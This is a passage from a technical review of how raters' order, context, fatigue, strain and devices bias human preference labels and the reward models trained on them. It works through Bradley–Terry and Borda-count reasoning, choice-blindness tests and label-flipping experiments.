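Two raters using the same form may hear the outputs in a different order or have been working for different lengths of time. When people compare two outputs, coming second seems to raise an output's chance of winning by only two or three percentage points. Ratings depend more on the other items in the test. In one set of listening tests, a speech system's score fell by 1.28 points on a five-point scale when listeners heard it only alongside other good systems. The evidence on tiredness is weaker, partly because working faster, changing standards and not paying attention are hard to tell apart.

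### The advantage of coming second

With the push $c$ for position from the first section, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+c\,x)}}$$

Here $x$ is 1 if A comes second and −1 if it comes first, and $c$ is the advantage of coming second. A negative $c$ would mean raters favour whatever comes first.

The music collection MusicPrefs gives an estimate of $c$. Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, had nine raters compare recordings from seven music generators. Raters could replay both recordings, and they judged fidelity (how clear the audio is) and musicality (how much it resembles conventional music) separately. When they did not declare a tie, they chose the second recording as more musical 52.4% of the time. If the two recordings are equally good, this gives

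$$c=\ln\frac{0.524}{0.476}\approx 0.10$$

The true value of $c$ is probably a little higher, because many pairs had a clear favourite and a small order effect rarely changes those choices. The estimate is also uncertain. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025) counts 2,049 musicality comparisons with a winner, which gives the 52.4% a 95% confidence interval of about 50.2% to 54.6%, or 0.01 to 0.18 as a gap. Even this interval treats every choice as independent, but some raters each supplied up to 16% of them, so one or two people with a habit of choosing the second recording could have produced much of the effect.

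For fidelity, the second recording had no significant advantage. But it would have needed about 52.3% of the 1,889 decided comparisons to reach statistical significance, so its advantage may not really differ between the two questions.

Counterbalancing removes an effect of this size almost completely. Two equally good systems each win 52.4% of comparisons when they come second and 47.6% when they come first, which averages to 50%. A system that is better by a full point wins 75.0% when it comes second and 71.1% when it comes first. The average is 73.1%, the same as it would be without any position effect. Huang and colleagues randomised the order for each pair, so no generator should have gained much from its position.

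If one system were always presented second, it would win 52.4% of comparisons with an equally good rival, and a reward model trained on the labels could score it 0.10 points too high. That error is small compared with the gap of about 1.0 between the best and worst generators for musicality. But MusicLDM scores only about 0.04 higher than the smallest version of MusicGen. If MusicGen were always presented second in comparisons between the two, it would win about 51.3% of them instead of 48.9%, and their ranking would reverse.

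A similar imbalance in chatbot data shows why the order of answers needs to be random. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that either the later answer made a stronger impression or stronger models had written more of the second answers. Raters had also scored each answer separately, and the second answer got the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This fits a real difference in quality, but position could have affected those scores too, because the same people scored both answers in the same task. Reversing the order of some pairs would have shown which explanation was right.

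The text and speech study in an earlier section also found a small advantage for the second answer. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), survey researchers report a preference for later options more often than for earlier ones, and the effects are generally modest.

The direction may reverse when people can choose without looking at both options. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the votes for the second suggestion, because users might have accepted the first without properly reading the alternative. The filter removes some careless votes, but it also makes the second suggestion the winner in every remaining pair, so a model that saw the pairs in their original order could match every label by always choosing the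 second.

### Order effects in LLM judges

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) asked three language models to judge 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. All three models favoured the second answer.

| Judge | Chose the second answer | Equivalent Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 0.08 |
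| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 0.46 |

The researchers shuffled the answers after people had voted, so the human choices in this dataset would fall on the second answer about half the time whatever order the voters had seen. The observed rate, almost exactly half, therefore doesn't show whether position affected them. The music raters are a better comparison. Two of the three judges have a position effect about the same size as the music raters', while Claude's is as large as human listeners' preference for a speech clip that is 6 decibels louder.

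*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people and models more fairly, by having both evaluate men and women in various professions. Half of the participants saw the man first and half the woman. The order had no significant effect on people and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in their scores, after allowing for the other factors. The figure was 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27% for GPT-4o. These are older models, and evaluating a person is a different task from choosing a chatbot answer.

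Position effects vary widely between judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which language models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Each pair appeared in both orders, and order decided the choice in 8% to 84% of pairs, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

Order effects also vary with the task. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.8% of pairs when it judged the words in speech clips. When asked which of two clips had faster speech, it chose whichever clip came second for 49.2% of pairs. The researchers conclude that models rely more on position when a task is harder for them.

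Counterbalancing is less effective when position effects are this large. Suppose that $c$ is 2 and one output is better by a full point. The judge chooses the better output 95% of the time when it comes second and 27% when it comes first. The average is 61%, compared with 73% without a position effect. The better output is still chosen more often overall, but the difference in quality appears less than half as large as it is.

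### When every system in the test is good

Raters who score one item at a time tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, even if all the items are good or all are bad. Psychologists call this *range-equalizing bias*. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured it in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, using speech from 187 sources, mostly text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Listeners had already rated all 187 in a single test on a five-point scale. The researchers then ran four new tests, each with roughly the best half of the sources from the test before. The smallest test had 11 sources, including five that were recordings of real people. Each of the 200 new listeners took part in only one test.

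| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest drop in a system's score | Rank correlation with original scores, top 11 | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | 304 | – | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

No clip from the top 11 systems received the lowest rating in the original test, but many did in the test with only those systems. Listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, so they had not completely forgotten what bad speech sounds like.

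The new tests used different listeners, who could have been stricter, but this cannot explain all of one system's 1.28-point drop in the smallest test. The same system fell by only 0.89 points in the test with 23 systems, which also used new listeners. It was the worst synthetic voice in both tests, as one would expect if listeners were stretching the scale. The speech of a professional audiobook reader gained 0.15 points in one of the new tests.

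Narrowing the range also made small differences easier to detect. In the original test, only two of the 55 pairs among the top 11 differed significantly, so most of that ranking was uncertain. The low correlation of 0.31 therefore partly reflects corrections to the original order. The two pairs that had differed significantly kept their order.

These results explain why a developer can't simply pool ratings from different tests. Suppose system X scores 4.0 and system Y scores 3.2 in a test of systems that vary widely in quality. A second laboratory tests X alongside only excellent systems, and X's score falls to 2.7. A quality predictor trained on Y's score from the first test and X's from the second would learn to rate Y above X. Adding a constant to every score from the second laboratory would not solve this, because the weakest systems' scores fall much further than those of the strongest.

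Cooper and Yamagishi point out that published scores for the text-to-speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but the scores probably fell partly because competing systems had improved. Using the same reference clips in every test does not fully prevent this problem. In earlier research that they summarise, scores still changed with the mix of other clips.

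Direct comparisons largely avoid the problem because they record which output the rater preferred, not its score on a scale. Cooper and Yamagishi describe these comparisons as an extreme case of narrowing the range.

### The influence of the previous item

The previous item can also change a rating. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed scores that online raters gave on a 100-point slider for how well translations preserved the meaning of a text. A translation scored higher after a good translation than after a bad one, by 0.18 standard deviations of a rater's scores.

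Averaging 15 raters' scores reduced the difference only to 0.12, because everyone who rated the same batch saw it in the same order. Giving each rater a separate random order would have turned the effect into noise. The researchers expect little effect on the ranking of the translation systems, whose outputs appeared in random order. But the scores of individual translations, which a quality predictor learns from, remain biased.

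In other tasks the effect was reversed. When raters judged which of two events happened first, they were less likely to give the same answer twice in a row. Among accurate raters, an answer that had a 50% chance of being given after the opposite answer would have had only about a 36% chance after the same answer. Raters may have expected the answers to alternate more often than they did, or the previous item may have made the next one look different by contrast. Beck and colleagues, whose earlier experiment on tweets appeared in the previous section, reported in 2024 that the order in which raters see tweets also affects how they judge them.

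### Speed, standards and attention over time

After an hour, a rater may work faster because the task has become familiar. Their standards may also have changed, so that an answer that would have earned a 4 at the start now earns a 3, or they may have stopped reading carefully. Working faster need not affect the labels. In the text and speech study, raters sped up over 20 trials, but average scores stayed stable.

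Practice can even improve judgments. In the translation data, the previous item influenced reliable raters about three times as strongly in the first third of a 100-sentence batch as in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think raters were still working out how to use the scale early on.

Other evidence suggests that people give fewer high ratings and positive labels as a task goes on. In *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho studied a long survey about the tasks in a job. The survey presented blocks of tasks in random order, and tasks that came later received lower average ratings. Similarly, Kern and colleagues' raters applied labels less often on their second pass through the tweets. Tired raters may have defaulted to "no", but by then they had also seen the tweets before, which could have made the language less shocking.

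A longer project shows how hard it is to separate the causes. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is what random labelling would give and 1 is perfect. With five labels to choose from, two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

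Working faster does not seem to have caused the decline in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped getting faster. They also worked at about the same pace whether or not they agreed about a tweet.

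Abdulmumin and colleagues see signs of "autopilot" in the students' runs of identical labels. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. But careful raters produce runs too. If the tweets come in random order and a share $p_i$ of them gets label $i$, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

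The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels even if no student repeats a label out of habit. An even mix of two labels would give 2.0. A change in the tweets, or in where the students drew the line between negative and neutral, could therefore account for much of the increase.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how soon after one another the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and judge borderline cases similarly. However, long gaps were most common in later batches, which coincided with deadlines and approaching exams. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting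 together, although the procedure hid their labels from one another. With only three raters, the study can't separate these explanations or show how common the pattern is.

People can also contradict themselves without any change in their standards. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time across 75 comparisons. Someone who chose their preferred answer with a fixed 80% probability each time would also match their earlier choice in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases. So a developer who sees a third of the labels change after a few days can't conclude that the rater's standards have shifted.

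### A strain that many raters share

A change that pushed many raters in the same direction would be more worrying than random inconsistency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that psychological strain could cause such a change, but they present no data that confirm it. They suggest that people who work under stress, or who repeatedly read about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice.

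In their model, a share $f$ of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more comforting answer by $\delta$. The overall probability then changes from $p_0$ to

$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those judgments, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fitted these labels exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher, about the same advantage that the music raters gave the second recording. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured either $f$ or $\delta$.

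Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem. Two people who each independently choose the comforting answer half the time agree on 50% of comparisons. If strain raises both their rates to 65%, they agree on $0.65^2+0.35^2=54.5\%$, so their labels look slightly more reliable. A check that removes raters who often disagree with the majority might remove the people who were not under strain. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same group would not help, because a model that had learned the shift would predict those labels more accurately.

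Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Outsiders can't test this without companies' internal records. The other four concern the finished models. For example, replies should be most validating when the topic is trauma or loneliness and least validating when the question is neutral. But a company could produce the same pattern by deliberately training a chatbot to be comforting.

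The planned pilot study would sample replies to 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. It would test whether the measures of emotional style are reliable, but it could not show that strain caused any difference. The preference labels in one of those stages came from GPT-4o, not from people.

Most of the evidence that this kind of work is distressing comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. As a stronger test, they suggest future experiments that randomly assign raters to stressful or neutral conditions and then give everyone the same comparisons. These experiments would need ethical review because the material could harm participants.

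## Why do these effects not simply average out?

Some of these effects do average out. If a developer randomises the order of the outputs, the advantage of coming second cancels out over many comparisons. But if a device favours certain outputs, its effect remains however many labels the developer collects. The reward model then learns a ranking that depends on how many raters used each device. That ranking can differ from what most raters chose, and from the average value people place on the outputs.

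### Which effects more labels remove

A pooled dataset shows how often raters chose A over B across all the conditions they worked under. If a share $\pi_z$ of the judgments comes from condition $z$, that frequency approaches

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sum_z \pi_z\,P(A \text{ preferred to } B\mid z)$$

More labels bring the observed frequency closer to this average, but they don't change the average itself.

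Suppose two images are equally good except that one is sharper. Phone users can't see the difference and choose at random, while desktop users choose the sharper image 73% of the time. If half the raters use phones, the sharper image wins about 62% of comparisons. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the margin of error from about ten percentage points to about one, but the 62% still describes neither group. Swapping the images from left to right doesn't help either, because desktop users still favor the sharper image whichever side it is on.

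Order is different because the developer controls how often each order is used, and swapping the outputs reverses the bias, so counterbalancing works. Random assignment leaves small imbalances, but *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that their effect on an output's score shrinks with the square root of its number of comparisons. For the music raters' advantage of 0.10, the typical error would be around 0.01 points after 100 comparisons and 0.001 after 10,000.

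Counterbalancing cancels the order effect only if coming second helps both outputs equally. If coming second raised a long answer's score by 0.3 points and a short one's by 0.1, counterbalancing would leave the long answer about 0.1 points ahead.

An effect that raises both scores equally also disappears, because only the gap between them matters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) models chatbot votes this way. Each group of raters, defined by age, ethnicity or politics, has its own adjustment for each chatbot, and the model subtracts one chatbot's adjustment from the other's. If the groups were devices instead, only the part of a device's effect that differs between outputs would remain. Opposite effects on phones and desktops can still cancel out by chance, but only for a particular mix of devices.

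### Reward models and the Borda count

With more than two outputs, the reward model has to combine many of these averages into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting theorist. For $n$ outputs, the count is

$$\text{BC}(A)=\frac1n\sum_B P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

where the comparison of A with itself counts as a tie. It is the average chance that A beats an output picked at random. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each output any score, independently of the others.

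The proof follows from how training works. Training stops when no small change to a score lowers the total penalty, and for A's score that happens when

$$\sum_B \sigma(s_A-s_B)=\sum_B P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score gap into a Bradley–Terry probability. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if A is compared once with each output, and the right side is the number A actually wins on average. Every output faces the same opponents, and raising an output's score raises its predicted wins, so the output with more actual wins must have the higher score.

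*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly described the choices. The ranking result holds without this assumption, so it applies to raters who disagree because of their devices.

### Three images on two devices

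Suppose that phone viewers value images A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, while desktop viewers value them at 0, 2 and 1. Everyone chooses the image they value more. If 75% of raters use phones, the choices and the fitted reward model look like this:

| Comparison | Phone viewers | Desktop viewers | Actual share choosing the first image | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | 75% | 60% |
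| A or C | A | C | 75% | 90% |
| B or C | B | B | 100% | 85% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, but each image's total is right. A's two win rates sum to 1.5 in both columns, B's to 1.25 and C's to 0.25. (Leaving out each image's tie with itself doesn't affect the order.) The model ranks A first, about 0.42 points ahead of B.

If a share $q$ of raters uses phones, the totals are $2q$ for A, $2-q$ for B and $1-q$ for C. A comes first only if $2q>2-q$, so more than two-thirds of raters must use phones.

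When between one half and two-thirds of raters use phones, the reward model ranks B above A even though most raters prefer A. With 60% phones, A beats each of the other images in 60% of comparisons, but its Borda total is 1.2 and B's is 1.4. The model scores B about 0.31 points higher and predicts that only 42% of raters would choose A over B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Ranking B first isn't necessarily a bad result, since every desktop viewer ranks A last and nobody ranks B last.

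Developers often change the voting rule without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before training. With very many raters per pair, A would win all its comparisons once phones passed 50%, and the data would no longer include the desktop viewers' choices. With three raters per pair, A would come first once phones passed about 61%.

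### What choices leave out

Now suppose that image A has a grotesquely malformed hand, too small to notice on a phone, and that desktop viewers value the image at −10 instead of 0. It was already their last choice, so they vote exactly as before. With 75% phones, the reward model still puts A first, by 1.5 to 1.25. But A's average value is now

$$0.75\times2+0.25\times(-10)=-1$$

while B's is still 1.25. For A to have the highest average value, more than 92% of raters would have to use phones.

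Real raters sometimes choose the output they like less, but they do this less often when the gap is large, so their error rate gives some information about how strongly they feel. If everyone in the example chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, lowering the desktop value from 0 to −10 would raise the share of phones that A needs from 67% to 74%, still far short of 92%. Desktop viewers already chose B over A 88% of the time, so even intense dislike of A can raise that rate by only 12 percentage points.

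A better training method can't fully solve this problem, because the missing information isn't in the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two outputs. The first is worth 0 to every rater, and the second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so the votes split evenly. They would also split evenly if the second output were worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the rest. The labels are the same in both cases, even though the second output's average value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

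*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that a limit remains when raters choose noisily and each supplies one label. The paper assumes that every output is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. If people choose a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time, and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee more than about 43% of the best possible average value. The guarantee from choosing the output with the highest Bradley–Terry score is between 18% and 43%. These figures are for the worst populations the researchers could construct, so results on a typical dataset could be much better.

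Several labels from the same person can reveal patterns that pooled win rates don't show. In the example, everyone who chooses A over B also chooses A over C, which suggests two groups with different rankings. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that hidden context often persists across one rater's labels. Even distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of scores instead of one, loses the link between a rater's labels because it treats every output separately.

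The average value isn't always the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But an extreme value may reflect better information instead of an extreme preference, if it comes from a defect that desktop viewers can see and phone viewers can't.

### Changing the mix of devices

A learned ranking can change even when nobody's taste does. If a developer moved its rating task from a website to a phone app, and the share of ratings made on phones rose from 60% to 75%, the reward model would switch from ranking B higher to ranking A higher. Someone comparing the old and new models could easily mistake this for a change in what people like.

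Later training can make the switch much larger. In the standard theory of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies an output's original probability by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is its reward and $k$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward outputs. If A and B start out equally likely and $k$ is 10, the trained system produces B about 21 times as often as A when 60% of the labels come from phones. When 75% do, it produces A about 64 times as often as B.

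No experiment covered here has varied only the mix of devices in this way, but one has varied the mix of people. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained language models on PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations described earlier. One version used every rater's labels. Another used a panel of 145 raters, chosen to match US adults on seven characteristics such as age, education and religion. A third kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of selection for such a panel.

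The researchers judged the models against 75 principles drawn from a representative group of Americans. Models trained on the panel's labels ranked first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat the unweighted one. Whose ratings count in a dataset can therefore change the finished model. But PRISM's raters held their own conversations with the chatbots, so selecting people also changed the prompts and the amount of data. They also trained on only one panel, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

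### Where the theorem stops

Real datasets don't draw pairs uniformly, and the ranking can change depending on which outputs are compared. Suppose the image generator in the example also produces two near-copies of C. With 75% phones, A's total becomes $4\times0.75=3$ and B's becomes $0.25+3=3.25$, so B overtakes A even though no one's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because language models often produce many slightly different versions of the same answer.

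The theorem also assumes that the two outputs in a pair are drawn independently. The Pick-a-Pic website violates this assumption by keeping the winning image on screen for the next comparison. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to such data, and they prove that the worst-case loss in average value can then be unlimited. They raise the same concern about chatbot leaderboards that show new and highly ranked models more often.

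The theorem uses only average win rates, so noisy choices don't invalidate it. But a real dataset may have only one label for a pair, or none, so a reward model can't match each output's true total. It has to estimate that total from similar outputs and prompts, using parameters shared by all its scores.

This sharing can make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. With unrestricted scores, an output that everybody prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail for reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons can reverse the unanimous one. Later work extended the result to more complex models. These constructed cases don't show how often trained reward models make such mistakes.

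When thousands of labels determine the same parameters, random errors on different prompts tend to cancel. But if desktop screens lead raters to prefer sharp images, that preference recurs across prompts, so the model can learn it as a general rule and apply it to images that nobody has rated.

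## How much of this do reward models pick up?

Nobody appears to have directly tested how much the effects of raters' devices and surroundings carry over into reward models. Experiments with deliberately flipped labels show that a reward model can be trained on many wrong labels with little change in accuracy. Image reward models have measurable biases towards vivid colours and attractive faces. These biases could come from the conditions in which people rated the images, from tastes that most raters share, or from the choice of which images to pair, and most studies can't separate these explanations.

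### An experiment nobody has run

To test whether headphones affect a reward model, a developer could randomly assign raters to judge several thousand pairs of audio clips through either headphones or a phone's loudspeaker. The developer would then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare how the two models score new clips. Because both groups hear the same pairs, the choice of pairs can't explain a difference in the scores.

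The experiment would also need a second headphone group, because reward models trained on labels from different people disagree somewhat even when everyone listens in the same way. The loudspeaker has an effect if the loudspeaker group's model differs from the two headphone groups' models by more than those two differ from each other.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on devices, volume, screens or rooms. The video model that takes viewing conditions as input was trained on votes cast on many phones, but its developers did not train separate reward models and compare them. In the tweet experiment, researchers trained a separate model on the labels from each layout, but those models classified tweets rather than scoring outputs.

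Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer. When they trained people or changed the question, every group judged the same pairs of routes, and the researchers learned a scoring rule from each group's choices. One of their results shows why a second group under the same condition is necessary. In the new game, training people in the regret rule had not changed how well their choices fitted it, but the scoring rules learned from their choices still led to good play more often than those learned from the untrained group's. The training may have changed the choices in some way that the measure of fit did not detect. With only ten people in each group, the groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to the training.

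Two studies of chatbot answers each lack a different part of the experiment. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same answers, but GPT-3.5, rather than people, supplied the labels. Liu and colleagues had the same people follow three procedures, but used different examples for each one.

### Raters who did not notice a swap

Another approach is to ask how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. In a *choice blindness* experiment, a researcher asks someone to choose between two things, secretly swaps them, and then asks the person to explain the choice. People often give reasons for a choice they didn't make. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps.

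Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 online raters, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. After half of the choices, raters saw a new page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked why. Four times per rater, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or which side of the screen either had been on.

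Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Of the 50 raters, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One rater had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then praised the substitute as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The written reasons were not all like this one:

| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Share |
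|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substitute | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models sorted the reasons into these groups, with some manual checking. The 69 reasons that fitted the original choice suggest that many raters remembered something about the answer they had picked. Some may have noticed a swap and assumed the website had made a mistake. Nine raters who had not objected to any swap later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

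Wu concludes that the circumstances of a judgment shape the preference a rater reports. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the swap came after the rater had chosen. An ordinary rating form would already have stored the original choice, and failing to notice the swap doesn't show that the rater would have chosen differently on another day. Repeating a comparison tests more directly whether the choice would change. The result does show that asking raters to explain or confirm their choices is a poor way to find mistakes in the labels.

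Wu also tested whether fifteen language models would accept a false account of their own choices. The models first judged a pair of answers and gave their reasons. Wu then calmly told them they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

Some models seem to have relied on the reasons they had written. When Wu first asked for a choice without reasons, acceptance of the false reminder rose significantly for four of the fifteen models. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open disagreement had a stronger effect than a false reminder. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other answer much better, the typical model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. These are older models, and a developer who asks an LLM judge for one verdict per pair would not send it such follow-up messages.

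### What happens when labels are wrong

In the last experiment, Wu measured how corrupted labels affect reward models. Wu flipped a random share of the labels in the Anthropic dataset's 160,800 training pairs, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion).

The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of what should happen. If raters prefer answer A with probability $p$, and someone flips a share $s$ of the labels, A wins in the corrupted data with probability

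$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ is below one half, $p'$ is above 50% whenever $p$ is. With enough labels, random flips should therefore bring the scores closer together without changing their order.

| Labels flipped | A one-point gap should shrink to | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 points | – |
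| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy is the share of 8,552 test pairs in which the reward model scores the rater's choice higher. The last column compares each model's ordering with the ordering from a model trained on the original labels. Two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not account for the whole 11%.

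Wu's main measure is the *reward margin*, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in the test pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Accuracy had barely changed at those levels, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss a problem of this size.

DeBERTa's result is close to what the formula predicts. A three-point gap should halve when 15% of labels are flipped, and a one-point gap should halve when 23% are. Any gap should shrink to less than half its size once more than 25% of labels are flipped, so Gemma's 33% must partly reflect how closely the model fitted the labels.

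A smaller margin is not necessarily harmful. If every score is halved, the same answer still scores highest. In RLHF, halving the rewards has the same effect as training less strongly towards them, which a developer can offset by adjusting a setting. Changes in the order of the answers are worse, because no such adjustment restores the original order.

To measure the effect on finished outputs, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the answer each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. Selecting with a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels raised this score by 0.335 compared with choosing at random, and the gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the gain was almost zero.

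The highest score from that useless model still rose when it had more answers to score. The highest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of eight, so a rising reward is not evidence that the outputs are improving.

### Flips on close pairs and a preference for length

Real mistakes are probably more common when two answers are nearly equal. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Flips on close pairs did far more damage and nearly eliminated the margin for both kinds of model. DeBERTa then ordered 40% of the test pairs differently, compared with 23% when the flips were on the clearest pairs.

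This is surprising, because errors on clear pairs should do more harm than errors on close ones. If raters prefer one answer 55% of the time in a close pair and 95% of the time in a clear one, flipping every label moves the Bradley–Terry gap from 0.2 to −0.2 in the close pair, but from 2.9 to −2.9 in the clear one. Wu judged closeness by a model's scores rather than by how much raters disagreed, which may help explain the result. If the result holds up, it matters here because a collection condition with a slight effect mostly changes choices that were already close.

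The corrupted models also gave more weight to length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With 50% flipped, Wu reports a rank correlation of 0.39, but the ordinary correlation was 0.15, about the same as at the start. The scores had shrunk towards zero by then, so the rank correlation may be the better guide to how the model ordered the answers.

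When half the labels are flipped at random, they no longer favour long answers or short ones. A reward model trained on them still has a preference for length, which must come from the model or the way it was trained. So a bias in a reward model does not prove that its raters had the same bias.

### From artificial flips to collection conditions

Wu chose how many labels to flip, so the experiment measures how sensitive reward models are to bad labels but doesn't show how many labels a noisy room or a small screen would change. The original labels also contained errors. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on about 63% of pairs, the rate expected if each side independently chose wrong about 24% of the time. Wu estimates that a smaller share of the original labels, 10% to 15%, were wrong.

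Some conditions resemble randomly flipped labels. The distracted raters in the first section choose at random on one comparison in five. Half of those choices are right by luck, so the effect is the same as flipping 10% of the labels. By Wu's figures, this would lower the accuracy of a model like DeBERTa by about one percentage point.

Conditions that favour a particular property affect reward models differently from random label errors. In the speech audit, a 6-decibel difference in loudness changed roughly 11% of the listeners' choices. If clip A were better than clip B by 0.2 points but 6 decibels quieter, raters would choose A only about 44% of the time, and a reward model that received the audio at its original level would learn to rank B higher. If 11% of the labels were instead flipped at random, the labels would still favour A 54% of the time. The amount of label noise that Wu's models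 tolerated therefore doesn't show how much loudness bias is safe.

### Why image reward models differ on brightness

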